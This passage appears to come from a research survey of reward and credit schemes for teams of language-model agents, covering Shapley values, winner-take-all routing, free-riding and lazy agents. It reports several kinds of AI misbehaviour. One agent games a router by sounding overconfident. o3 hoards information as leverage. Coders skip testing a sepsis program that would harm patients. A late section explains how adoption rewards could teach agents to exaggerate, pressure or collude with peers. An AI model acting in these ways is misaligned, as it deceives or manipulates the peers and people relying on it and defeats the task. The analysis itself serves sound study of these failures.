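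Suppose B has posted its patch and A posts its script 80% of the time. The average result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so A gets 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08 for posting and 0.5 − 0.82 = −0.32 for staying silent. The gap is 0.4, the same as A's marginal contribution, so COMA gives A just as strong a reason to post. But 0.08 is far too small a reward for a script that raises the group's chance of success by 0.4, and it shrinks further as A posts more often. The influence reward has the same property.

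In 2017, COMA learned faster and performed better than similar methods at controlling groups of units in the video game StarCraft. But COMA, like the influence reward, averages over alternative actions, which is impractical with free-form text. Deleting a message and letting the rest of the group continue is easier.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to two language models that solve mathematics problems together. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's raw credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers without the reasoning. This credit is 0 if the Solver is right both times, and negative if the Solver is right alone but wrong after reading the reasoning. It is close to an outcome-weighted adoption reward with a single adopter.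 The Solver's own credit combines its scores with and without the Thinker, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

The table compares shared reward with this counterfactual credit on two sets of problems.

| Model used for both agents | MATH500, shared | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
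| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across these and three other test sets, counterfactual credit scored higher than shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the evidence for an advantage is weak. The gains on MATH500 were only 5 to 11 questions out of 500, AMC23 has only 40 questions, and each figure comes from a single run. With a different training algorithm, counterfactual credit lowered the MATH500 score of Olmo 3 7B from 87.0% to 84.4%. Counterfactual credit also required more computation. The trained Solvers did use the reasoning they received, since removing the Thinker lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the three pairs tested.

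Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which the two agents rate their own and each other's work. A verifier first gives both agents +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings then shift each agent's reward by at most 0.2. The agent with the higher rating gets more of the credit when the answer is right and more of the blame when it is wrong, so exaggerating its role helps an agent only when the answer is right. A wrong answer still earns a negative reward, whatever the ratings. The method did better than shared reward in 6 of 15 comparisons, worse in 3 and the same in 6.

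### Dividing the gain

Marginal contributions can add up to more than the total gain. In the example above, the two contributions together raise the chance of success by 0.4, but the marginal contributions sum to 0.7. This is because 0.3 of the gain requires both the script and the patch, and each agent receives full credit for it. When contributions duplicate each other, the marginal contributions can add up to less than the total gain. Suppose A and B post equivalent fixes, and either one alone would raise success to 0.9. Removing just one fix would not change the chance of success, so both marginal contributions are 0, even though the group gained 0.4.

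The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. An agent's Shapley value is how much it adds to the result when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values sum to exactly 0.4. For the two equivalent fixes, each agent would get 0.2. In general, with N agents,

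φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] × [R(C ∪ {i}) − R(C)]

where C runs over every group of agents that excludes i, |C| is the number of agents in it, and R is the result a group achieves.

Calculating Shapley values requires the result of every possible subgroup, which means 512 subgroups for nine agents and over a million for twenty. If results vary by chance, the designer also has to run each subgroup many times. Even then, a single number cannot describe agents that depend on one another. A's Shapley value of 0.25 is higher than the 0.1 its script achieves alone and lower than the 0.4 the group would lose without it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the result of every subgroup only if the agents never interact.

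*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to help language models negotiate how to share rewards, without training them. In its simplest game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave through a door and collect 10. Neither can gain anything alone, so each should get half of the net gain of 9. The agent that escapes should therefore give its partner 5.5, which covers the 1 lost and the partner's 4.5 share. Copies of DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed to cooperate without negotiation and did so only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. With the full procedure, which prompts agents to reason about what they contributed, they cooperated and split the gain roughly evenly.

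For longer tasks, however, the paper's formula gives an agent's marginal contribution to the full group instead of its Shapley value. This is because the formula multiplies the weight for every subgroup by that same marginal contribution, and the weights sum to 1. For the script and the patch, it would give 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.25 and 0.15. The agents also estimate the marginal contribution from the log of one completed task and do not repeat the task with an agent missing.

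Hua and colleagues compared payments in a simulated software company with an index of each role's contribution, based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines and made half of the fixes, which amounted to 31–47% of the total on the index, but it received 25% of the payment. The chief technology officer also received 25%, although its two decisions amounted to 5–12% on the index. For a drawing program, every role's share of the payment was within 3.8 percentage points of its range on the index. The paper says in one place that humans assigned these rewards, so it is unclear how much of the split came from the agents' negotiation. The index also measures how much each role produced, not what the company would have lost without it.

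### Rewarding only the selected agent

When a coordinator picks one agent's output, it can avoid dividing credit by rewarding only that agent. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse this rule, which they call winner-take-all. In their model, a router scores each agent's answer and deploys one, usually favouring higher scores. The selected agent receives the reward for the deployed answer and the others receive nothing. An agent therefore earns a reward only if it is selected and its answer is correct, which seems safer than a flat bonus for each adoption.

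Yet this rule can reward an agent for making the system worse. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time, agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and the router picks each of them equally often. The system is right 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75% of the time. Agent 1 then learns to word its answers more confidently, and the router starts to pick it 80% of the time. The system's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%, but agent 1's average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.48. Agent 2's average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.18. The system loses 0.09 because agent 2 loses 0.27 and agent 1 gains only 0.18.

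Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general result. Let Uᵢ be agent i's expected reward under winner-take-all. Because somebody always receives the reward for the deployed answer, the system's expected reward J is the sum of all the agents' U. The system gradient for agent i is therefore

∇ᵢJ = ∇ᵢUᵢ + ∇ᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Uⱼ

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's parameters. Winner-take-all follows only ∇ᵢUᵢ and omits the effect on everyone else. Its bias is −∇ᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Uⱼ, which comes from the reward that agent i takes from its competitors.

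The earlier two-agent example, in which the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time, also covers cases where only one agent is right.

| Correct answers | Agent 1's reward under winner-take-all | Agent 1's marginal contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In each row, agent 1's reward is its marginal contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. The bottom row is the most worrying for an adoption scheme because agent 1 usually blocks a correct answer but loses nothing for doing so.

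The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, for example by picking at random. A router that judges answers is more useful, but it gives agents a reason to influence its judgement. Ben-Gal and Tong warn that such training can favour risky answers over good, safe ones.

They confirmed the effect in eight small simulated systems where they could calculate every reward exactly. Winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight, achieving an average of 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99%. They also looked for the bias in language models, but their measurements were too noisy to detect it.

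### Reducing the noise with a baseline

Shared reward avoids this bias but is noisy. A designer can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what the group would have achieved anyway. The system gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own output.

For example, suppose B has posted its patch and A posts its script with probability p. The expected result is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), so raising p from 0 to 1 gains 0.4. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 whether or not A posts leaves 0.4p, and the gain is still 0.4. But if the baseline were 0.5 when A posts and 0.3 when it does not, the gain would drop to 0.2, and training would undervalue the script.

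The same argument holds for any number of possible outputs. Their probabilities always sum to 1, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount:

Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σₐ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The left-hand side is the average of Ψᵢ over agent i's possible outputs a. Because this average is 0, the average of ΨᵢB is also 0 for any baseline B that does not depend on agent i's output. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that COMA's average over alternative actions meets this condition. The result the group would get without agent i also meets it. Marginal contribution therefore moves training in the same direction on average as shared reward, and can help only by reducing noise.

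A baseline can easily break the condition by accident. Ben-Gal and Tong's algorithm compares several answers that an agent gives to the same prompt. When they let the baseline for one answer use the agent's other answers in 40 small simulated systems, the median bias was 17% of the size of the system gradient.

Estimating the baseline can also add more noise than it removes. The router's system grades only the deployed answer, so it has to estimate how the other answers would have scored. One standard correction divides each grade by the probability that the router picks that agent. If the router picks an agent 1% of the time, that agent's grades are multiplied by 100.

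Ben-Gal and Tong measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three copies of Llama-3.2-3B with different instructions. Training on the exact marginal contribution would have had only 37% of the noise of shared reward. The estimate with the standard correction had 1.9 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 15 times by the end, when the router rarely picked some agents. A modified estimate that avoided the division had 73% of the noise of shared reward but did not improve training over it. Across seven runs, the modified estimate raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and shared reward raised it by 4.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

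They expected divided credit to matter more in larger groups, where a shared reward depends on the luck of more peers. Before training, they measured the noise of another estimate of marginal contribution, in which an answer's correctness is predicted from the number of other answers that agree with it. For one type of agent, this estimate's noise was 41% of that of shared reward in a team of three, 15% in a team of six and 9% in a team of nine.

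They then trained teams of nine on GSM8K. Each team had three untrained agents and two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all reward and one from its estimated marginal contribution. The copies in a team got the same problems and selected answers, which removed much of the luck from the comparison. The main test used 15 teams and three learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters).

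| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The figures are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after 500 updates. The copy that learned from its marginal contribution beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would very rarely happen by chance (p = 0.000075). At the highest of the three rates, 4 of the 10 copies with shared reward lost more than 5 points, while none of the copies with marginal contribution did.

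This experiment is good evidence that dividing credit speeds up learning in larger groups. Winner-take-all also did well, but the experiment does not show that it is safe, because the router picked answers at random, which removes the bias and leaves only differences in noise. The agents also did not read one another's answers, so none of them could adopt a peer's contribution.

### Help that the beneficiary cannot see

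Sometimes an agent benefits from a peer's action without knowing that the peer did anything. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a game with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 if both doors open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether a peer left it there or nobody had touched it.

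Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including COMA. Agents trained with any of them opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with COMA or one of three other methods designed for groups almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Telling each agent which action it had just taken did help. The agents had a memory, so they could connect an earlier decision to drop the key with the later reward. Agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method then learned to open both doors, though not reliably. COMA and two other group methods still failed. The basic method became more consistent with an additional term in the training formula that corrects for how the shared reward changes as the agents' policies change.

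These agents were small networks, and language models that can talk to each other might agree to share the key. But the game shows a weakness in any scheme that relies on adopters to report who helped them, because the second agent has nothing to report. A log kept by the game would solve that problem. A designer could then reward an agent each time a peer picked up the key it had dropped, instead of waiting for both doors to open. Nobody tested this, and it could also teach agents to pass the key back and forth without opening either door.

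### Credit for reused work

In the key game, the shared reward arrives later as the number of agents grows, because each has to find the key and its own door. The delay can be much longer for reused work, since a peer may adopt a script weeks after another agent posted it. By then, further training may have changed the posting agent's policy. Ben-Gal and Tong's guarantees apply only to outputs from the current policy, so late credit may reinforce something the agent would no longer write.

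A system can reward a contribution before the final result arrives by estimating its value. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes methods that reward intermediate steps for estimated progress or for the information they provide. Applied to a shared script, such a method would reward the author according to how much the script is likely to help. But the author could then get more reward by making the script look useful to the estimator.

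When agents modify each other's work in a chain, one could credit each agent with what it added at the time. B's patch can only come after A's script, so A would get 0.1 and B would get 0.3. That gives A little reason to write scripts that others can build on. Crediting each agent with its marginal contribution, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, accounts for the patch's dependence on the script, but the credits sum to 0.7 for a total gain of 0.4. The excess grows with the length of the chain. If five successive edits are all indispensable to a total gain of 0.4, each has a marginal contribution of 0.4 and the credits sum to 2.

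Shapley values would give each of the five edits 0.08. But if the scheme divides credit by edit, an agent could raise its share to 0.13 by splitting its edit into two indispensable parts, because each of the resulting six parts would get about 0.067. None of the experiments above tested how agents respond to any of these ways of dividing credit.

Valuing one contribution in a chain means working out what would have happened without it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes a method for teams of language models that share a record of their messages. The method restarts the team from the point where an agent wrote a message, tries different messages there, and compares the outcomes. The comparison is exact if the agents rely only on the recorded messages, but not if they also use information that the record leaves out. Reuse over long periods can easily violate this condition. For example,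 if developers have since trained an adopter on A's script, deleting the script from the record does not remove its effect on the adopter's parameters.

The comparison must also give the adopter a chance to solve the problem by itself. Li and colleagues do this by letting the Solver attempt each problem without the Thinker's reasoning, but repeating a long project would take as much work as the project itself. A quick check can be misleading. Suppose an adopter succeeds 90% of the time with a script and 50% of the time if it must submit immediately without one. The script seems to add 40 percentage points. If the adopter would have reached 80% after another hour of work, the script adds only 10 points and saves an hour. And if another agent would have posted an equivalent script the next day, the first script's author deserves credit for only one day of earlier use, however many adoptions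 the log eventually records.

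## When do agents free-ride on the group?

Free-riding means benefiting from the group's work while contributing little to it. An agent that writes a tip for its peers uses time and tokens it could have used on its own task, while the whole group benefits. Whether an agent does better by free-riding depends mostly on how much of a contribution's value the contributor receives.

Suppose a contribution raises the group's total result by 0.3 and costs its contributor 0.1, and the agents split the total equally. In a group of two, the contributor's share of the gain is 0.15, so contributing pays. In a group of four, the share is only 0.075, so the agent does better by staying silent, even though its silence costs the group a net 0.2. With a gain of Δ, a cost of c and n agents, an agent contributes only if

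Δ/n > c

A bonus of b for each of k adopters changes the condition to

Δ/n + bk > c

If b is 0.02 and all three peers adopt the contribution, the contributor in the group of four receives 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.135, which again covers the cost of contributing.

But the bonus rewards an agent for getting its contributions adopted, whether or not they are useful. Suppose the agent could instead put 0.02 of effort into wording a worthless tip so persuasively that all three peers adopt it. It would net 0.135 − 0.1 = 0.035 from the useful tip and 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 from the worthless one. Larger groups make this worse, because the total bonus grows while the agent's share of the group's result shrinks. In a group of ten, nine adoptions earn 0.18. An agent could profit from a contribution that takes 0.1 of effort and lowers the group's total by almost 0.8, because its own share of that loss is less than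 0.08.

This argument depends on the private cost, and language models don't get tired, so in training it has to come from the set-up, such as a penalty for long answers or a limit on steps that the agent also needs for its own task. Without it, dividing the group's reward by four would not change which behaviour earns the most. When rewards are only numbers, a designer can also give every agent the full 0.3 instead of a share. That removes the incentive to free-ride, but leaves the noise that makes shared rewards slow to learn from.

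### Holmström's theorem

When rewards are real payments, someone has to fund them. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that a team can't fully prevent free-riding if its payments always add up to exactly its joint result. When everyone puts in the effort that is best for the team, at least one member would gain by working less. The theorem covers teams whose members choose how hard to work, bear the burden of that work themselves and are paid according to the joint result alone.

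To choose the right amount of effort, an agent must receive the full value of any improvement it makes. The payer cannot tell who made the improvement, so it would have to pay that full value to everyone. In a group of four, an improvement worth 0.3 would require payments of 1.2. (The equal split worked for the group of two because contributing was all or nothing. If those agents could vary their effort by degrees, each would stop once half of the extra gain no longer covered the extra cost.)

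Holmström's solution was to let the payments total less than the result is worth. For example, an outsider could pay the agents the result's full value if the group achieves what full effort would produce, and nothing otherwise. If four contributions are worth 1.2 in total, each agent earns 0.3 when all four contribute, and an agent that shirks saves 0.1 in effort but loses 0.3. But a single unlucky failure means nobody is paid, and an agent that expects a peer to shirk has no reason to work.

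The theorem also does not rule out an efficient scheme based on adoption, because a log of adoptions gives the payer information beyond the joint result. Whether such a scheme exists depends on how closely adoption tracks useful effort.

### A payoff meant to prevent free-riding

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, combine a shared reward, a group penalty and a bonus in a scheme called MAC-SPGG. Several language models work on a task in sequence. Each reads the previous model's output, or all earlier outputs, and writes its own. The last model's output is the group's answer. Agent i's reward is

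Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·1[C < B] + γ(cᵢ/B)C

Here ℓᵢ is the agent's cost, for instance in tokens, cᵢ is the score of its own output, and C is the score of the final answer. The agents share a reward of ρC equally. If C falls below a threshold B, each of them loses P. The last term is a bonus that multiplies the agent's own score by the group's. In the first version of the paper, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a bonus of γcᵢ²/B, which depends only on the agent's own score. The scheme mixes individual and group-contingent rewards, but neither bonus depends on whether later models use the agent's work, so there is no adoption reward.

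According to the paper's theorem, there is exactly one equilibrium for suitable values of ρ, γ and P, and in it every agent contributes and the group reaches the threshold. In an equilibrium of this kind, no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the sequence.

The theorem assumes away much of the free-riding problem. It requires ρ/n to exceed every agent's cost of raising its score by a further unit. The last agent's score is the group's score, so its equal share covers its cost without a bonus, just as in the group of two above. Liang and colleagues also assume that every agent's score is above some positive minimum, on the grounds that a language model always writes something when prompted. Every agent therefore makes a positive contribution by assumption, whatever the reward.

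In the experiments, each model had a separate policy that guided how it wrote its output, and training adjusted these policies. In a group of Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, where each model saw only the previous output, the mechanism raised accuracy from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three copies of Qwen3-8B improved from 77% to 94% on GSM8K.

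But a single Qwen3-8B, given a few worked examples, scored 92% on GSM8K. Teams without the mechanism did much worse than their best member, and adding it mostly made up for that loss. The comparison also switched the whole mechanism on or off, without testing the shared reward alone. The gain could have come from the bonus, the shared reward or better settings, so these results don't show that the bonus prevented free-riding.

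### Language models in public goods games

Economists study free-riding with public goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. With an endowment of e, a contribution of cᵢ, a multiplier α and N players, player i ends up with

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + αΣⱼcⱼ/N

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.6. When all seven agents share a pot, a contributed token creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to its contributor. Before each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts explained the rules but did not ask the models to cooperate.

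| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They contributed less on average, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing by pointing out that this maximised its own payoff. But the evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. o3-mini never free-rode at medium effort, and the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

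Results from 2026 also suggest that there is no general rule. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eleven models completed a public goods game. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less, whereas human contributions typically decline. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All four of Anthropic's frontier models were between 69.0% and 71.5%, and OpenAI's two newest small models were between 1.5% and 6.3%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the developer from that of model size, but it shows that a designer can't assume one model will behave like another.

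Human groups commonly deter free-riders by letting members punish them, but this creates a second free-riding problem because the punisher pays for the punishment while everyone benefits from the resulting cooperation. Language models also seem to use punishment badly. In the 2026 benchmark, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment.

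### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents lost nothing by sharing in the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues, yet o3 reached only 17% of the best achievable output and o3-mini 50%. The two models probably failed for different reasons. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained such language, and it answered 95% of its peers' requests in the ordinary game. When software sent every possible request automatically, o3-mini's output fell to 17% of the optimum. It may have struggled with the number of requests, though Yadav and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to cooperate.

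In another test, the agents received explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit finished tasks immediately. These instructions raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99%, more than the bonus for sharing did, and o3's by 83%, less than half the gain from the bonus. Clear instructions are therefore worth trying before a reward, since they don't give agents a new score to inflate.

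The bonus also encouraged unnecessary sharing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's truthful sends rose from 108 to 126 per 100 requests with the bonus, while its output grew by only 1%. The game ignored duplicates, so agents could not earn more by sending the same piece to the same peer repeatedly. A real platform would need a similar rule.

### Lazy agents in training

Training can also produce agents that do almost nothing. Researchers call them lazy agents, a term from older work on small game-playing agents. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) suggests that such agents may fail to contribute because they cannot tell whether they caused the team's reward.

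Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same behaviour in a pair of language models trained with the ReMA method. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the reasoning. Both learn from whether the final answer is correct. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly left its turns blank or copied and summarised what the planner had written. To measure the reasoning agent's influence, the researchers hid one step from the model and recorded how much the predicted next step changed. This influence fell towards zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

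This behavior was not free-riding in the economic sense, because one network played both roles under different instructions, and neither role had effort of its own to save. Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so those that succeeded received extra reinforcement.

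That explanation is incomplete. According to the paper, short failures also receive a milder penalty, but dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger, so the bias should discourage laziness when the pair fails.

The paper's version removes the division and adds a bonus based on each step's measured influence on the partner's next step. It also rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. The experiments then removed one component at a time.

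| Training | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| Full new method | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| New method, with division by turns | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| New method, without the influence bonus | 52.5% | 45.3% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of language models trained with and without a reward for influencing a peer. The bonus seems to have helped, although the difference on AMC23 is only four questions. The bonus measures influence on the next step, whether or not the partner used the idea, and the agents were also rewarded for correct answers, so it is not a pure adoption reward.

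Low output per agent does not by itself show that agents are free-riding. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted the formula N^(t−1) to each agent's efficiency in a debate of N agents, and found t to be at most 0.13. By that formula, each agent in a team of ten would be at most 13% as productive as one working alone. The paper links this decline to redundancy, since the agents' answers are highly correlated, and does not claim that they make less effort. Rewarding these agents for working harder would not help much if they all kept making the same mistakes.

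### Free-riding on checking

Adopters can also free-ride by copying a contribution without testing it, which spares them the test but leaves the risk to the group. Suppose a tip has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would lower the group's result by 0.3, and a test that would reveal the fault lowers the tester's own reward by 0.02. The test improves the group's result by 0.06 on average, so somebody should run it. But if a group of four splits its result equally, the tester gains only 0.015 from that improvement, less than the 0.02 it loses by running the test.

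If the fault would harm only the agent that adopts it, individual reward would solve this problem, because that agent would bear the whole expected loss of 0.06. Group-contingent reward spreads the loss across the group, which weakens each agent's reason to test. Even if an agent's share of the benefit justifies testing, it would prefer that a peer run the test when one test protects everybody. An adoption bonus doesn't help, because the contributor earns as much from an untested copy as from a tested one, and an agent that finds a fault earns nothing. A designer could instead reward the tester for its marginal contribution, which is the loss its test prevents.

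Apparent agreement may also discourage checking. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that telling models about a consensus among roughly two peers was enough to make them give up their independent judgement. The models could not exchange messages, and the experiment tested conformity without rewarding adoption.

The most detailed evidence on missing checks comes from software teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All agents in a team used the same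 model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team can therefore be unsafe even if its model is more capable or did well on another task.

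To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had a language model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught and averaged over five models, and how much of that advantage remained after accounting for the three behaviours.

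| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage after accounting for checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out the requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible.

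Testing and fixing account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but this is a correlation, because the agents decided whether to test. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility. They did not vary rewards, and agents often ignored faults because the faults lay outside their assigned modules. Rewarding every agent a little more for the group's success might therefore change nothing. Giving one agent both the job of checking and the authority to fix what it finds addresses the cause more directly, and no agent can then leave the test to another.

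### Sharing part of the reward

Between purely individual reward and a fully shared one, agents can keep part of their own reward and give away the rest. Willis and colleagues calculate how much they can keep. Each agent retains a share s and divides the remainder equally among its n − 1 peers, so its final reward is

rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

In their two-player example, an agent gains 1 by acting selfishly or gives its peer 3 by cooperating. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and transfers the rest, the agent receives s for acting selfishly and 3(1 − s) for cooperating, so it does better by cooperating when s is below 3/4. With three players, where cooperation gives each peer 1.5, s must be below 3/5. Extending the example to ten players lowers the limit to 1/4. In the social dilemmas they study, keeping 1/n in a group of n agents is always low enough, because every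 agent then receives an equal share of the total.

Sharing all rewards equally can make learning harder. Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, trained six small agents, organised into three pairs, in the river-cleaning game Cleanup. Each agent had a second policy that learned how much reward to keep, how much to share with its partner and how much to share with everyone. Agents that started with full sharing and then adjusted it earned 34.2% more than agents that shared everything throughout. Agents that always shared only within their pair earned slightly more than those that adjusted, but their earnings were less equal. New agents that used the learned shares from the start and kept them fixed earned the most, slightly more than agents that shared only within pairs. The test involved one game and no language models.

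Transfers can also be smaller if they go only to the agents that help. In another three-player example from Willis and colleagues, each agent can benefit only one particular peer. If agents transfer reward only to the peer whose choice affects them, each can keep up to 3/4 of its reward, compared with 3/5 when it gives equal shares to both peers. With an adoption log, each adopter could give a share of its result to the contributor whose work it used. But a share of the adopter's whole result would also reward contributors for success the adopter would have achieved anyway, so a contributor's best strategy might be to get strong agents to adopt something trivial.

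## Does the reward lead agents to put pressure on their peers?

An agent rewarded when peers adopt its contributions can earn more by influencing those peers instead of improving its contributions. It can exaggerate a contribution's benefits, recommend it repeatedly, claim expertise, threaten peers that refuse, or offer favours in return, such as adopting their work, which is a form of collusion. These tactics count as pressure because they raise adoption without making the contribution more useful or helping peers judge it better.

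### From adoption to pressure

Adoption rewards may lead agents to pressure their peers. A contributor earns more when more peers adopt its work, and it can win adopters through better work or through pressure. Training then reinforces whichever method wins adopters with less effort.

What is cheap in training depends largely on what the model already does, because an algorithm can reinforce only behaviour that appears in its samples. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each behaviour has an adjustable score, and an update changes that score on average in proportion to

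p(r − r̄)

where p is the probability of the behaviour, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose an agent with ten peers writes a plain message 68% of the time and wins 2 adopters, overclaims 30% of the time and wins 3, and finds a better method 2% of the time and wins 6. The average is 2.38 adopters. The push towards overclaiming is 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.19, and the push towards the better method is 0.02 × 3.62 = 0.07. At first, training strengthens overclaiming more than twice as fast, even though the better method wins twice as many adopters. The better method would prevail in a long enough run, but a real run may end before that happens.

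The argument fails if peers test contributions before adopting them, because an exaggerated tip earns no reward if the test exposes it. It also fails for harmful advice if the contributor's reward falls when adopters do worse, or if peers have learned to resist bad advice.

Testing the argument requires experiments that measure whether models can influence one another when prompted to, and others that measure whether they learn from a reward to apply pressure without being prompted.

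### What agents can do when told to

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion. They did not train or reward the influencer, so their results measure how well it can influence another agent when told to. The influencers were frontier models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

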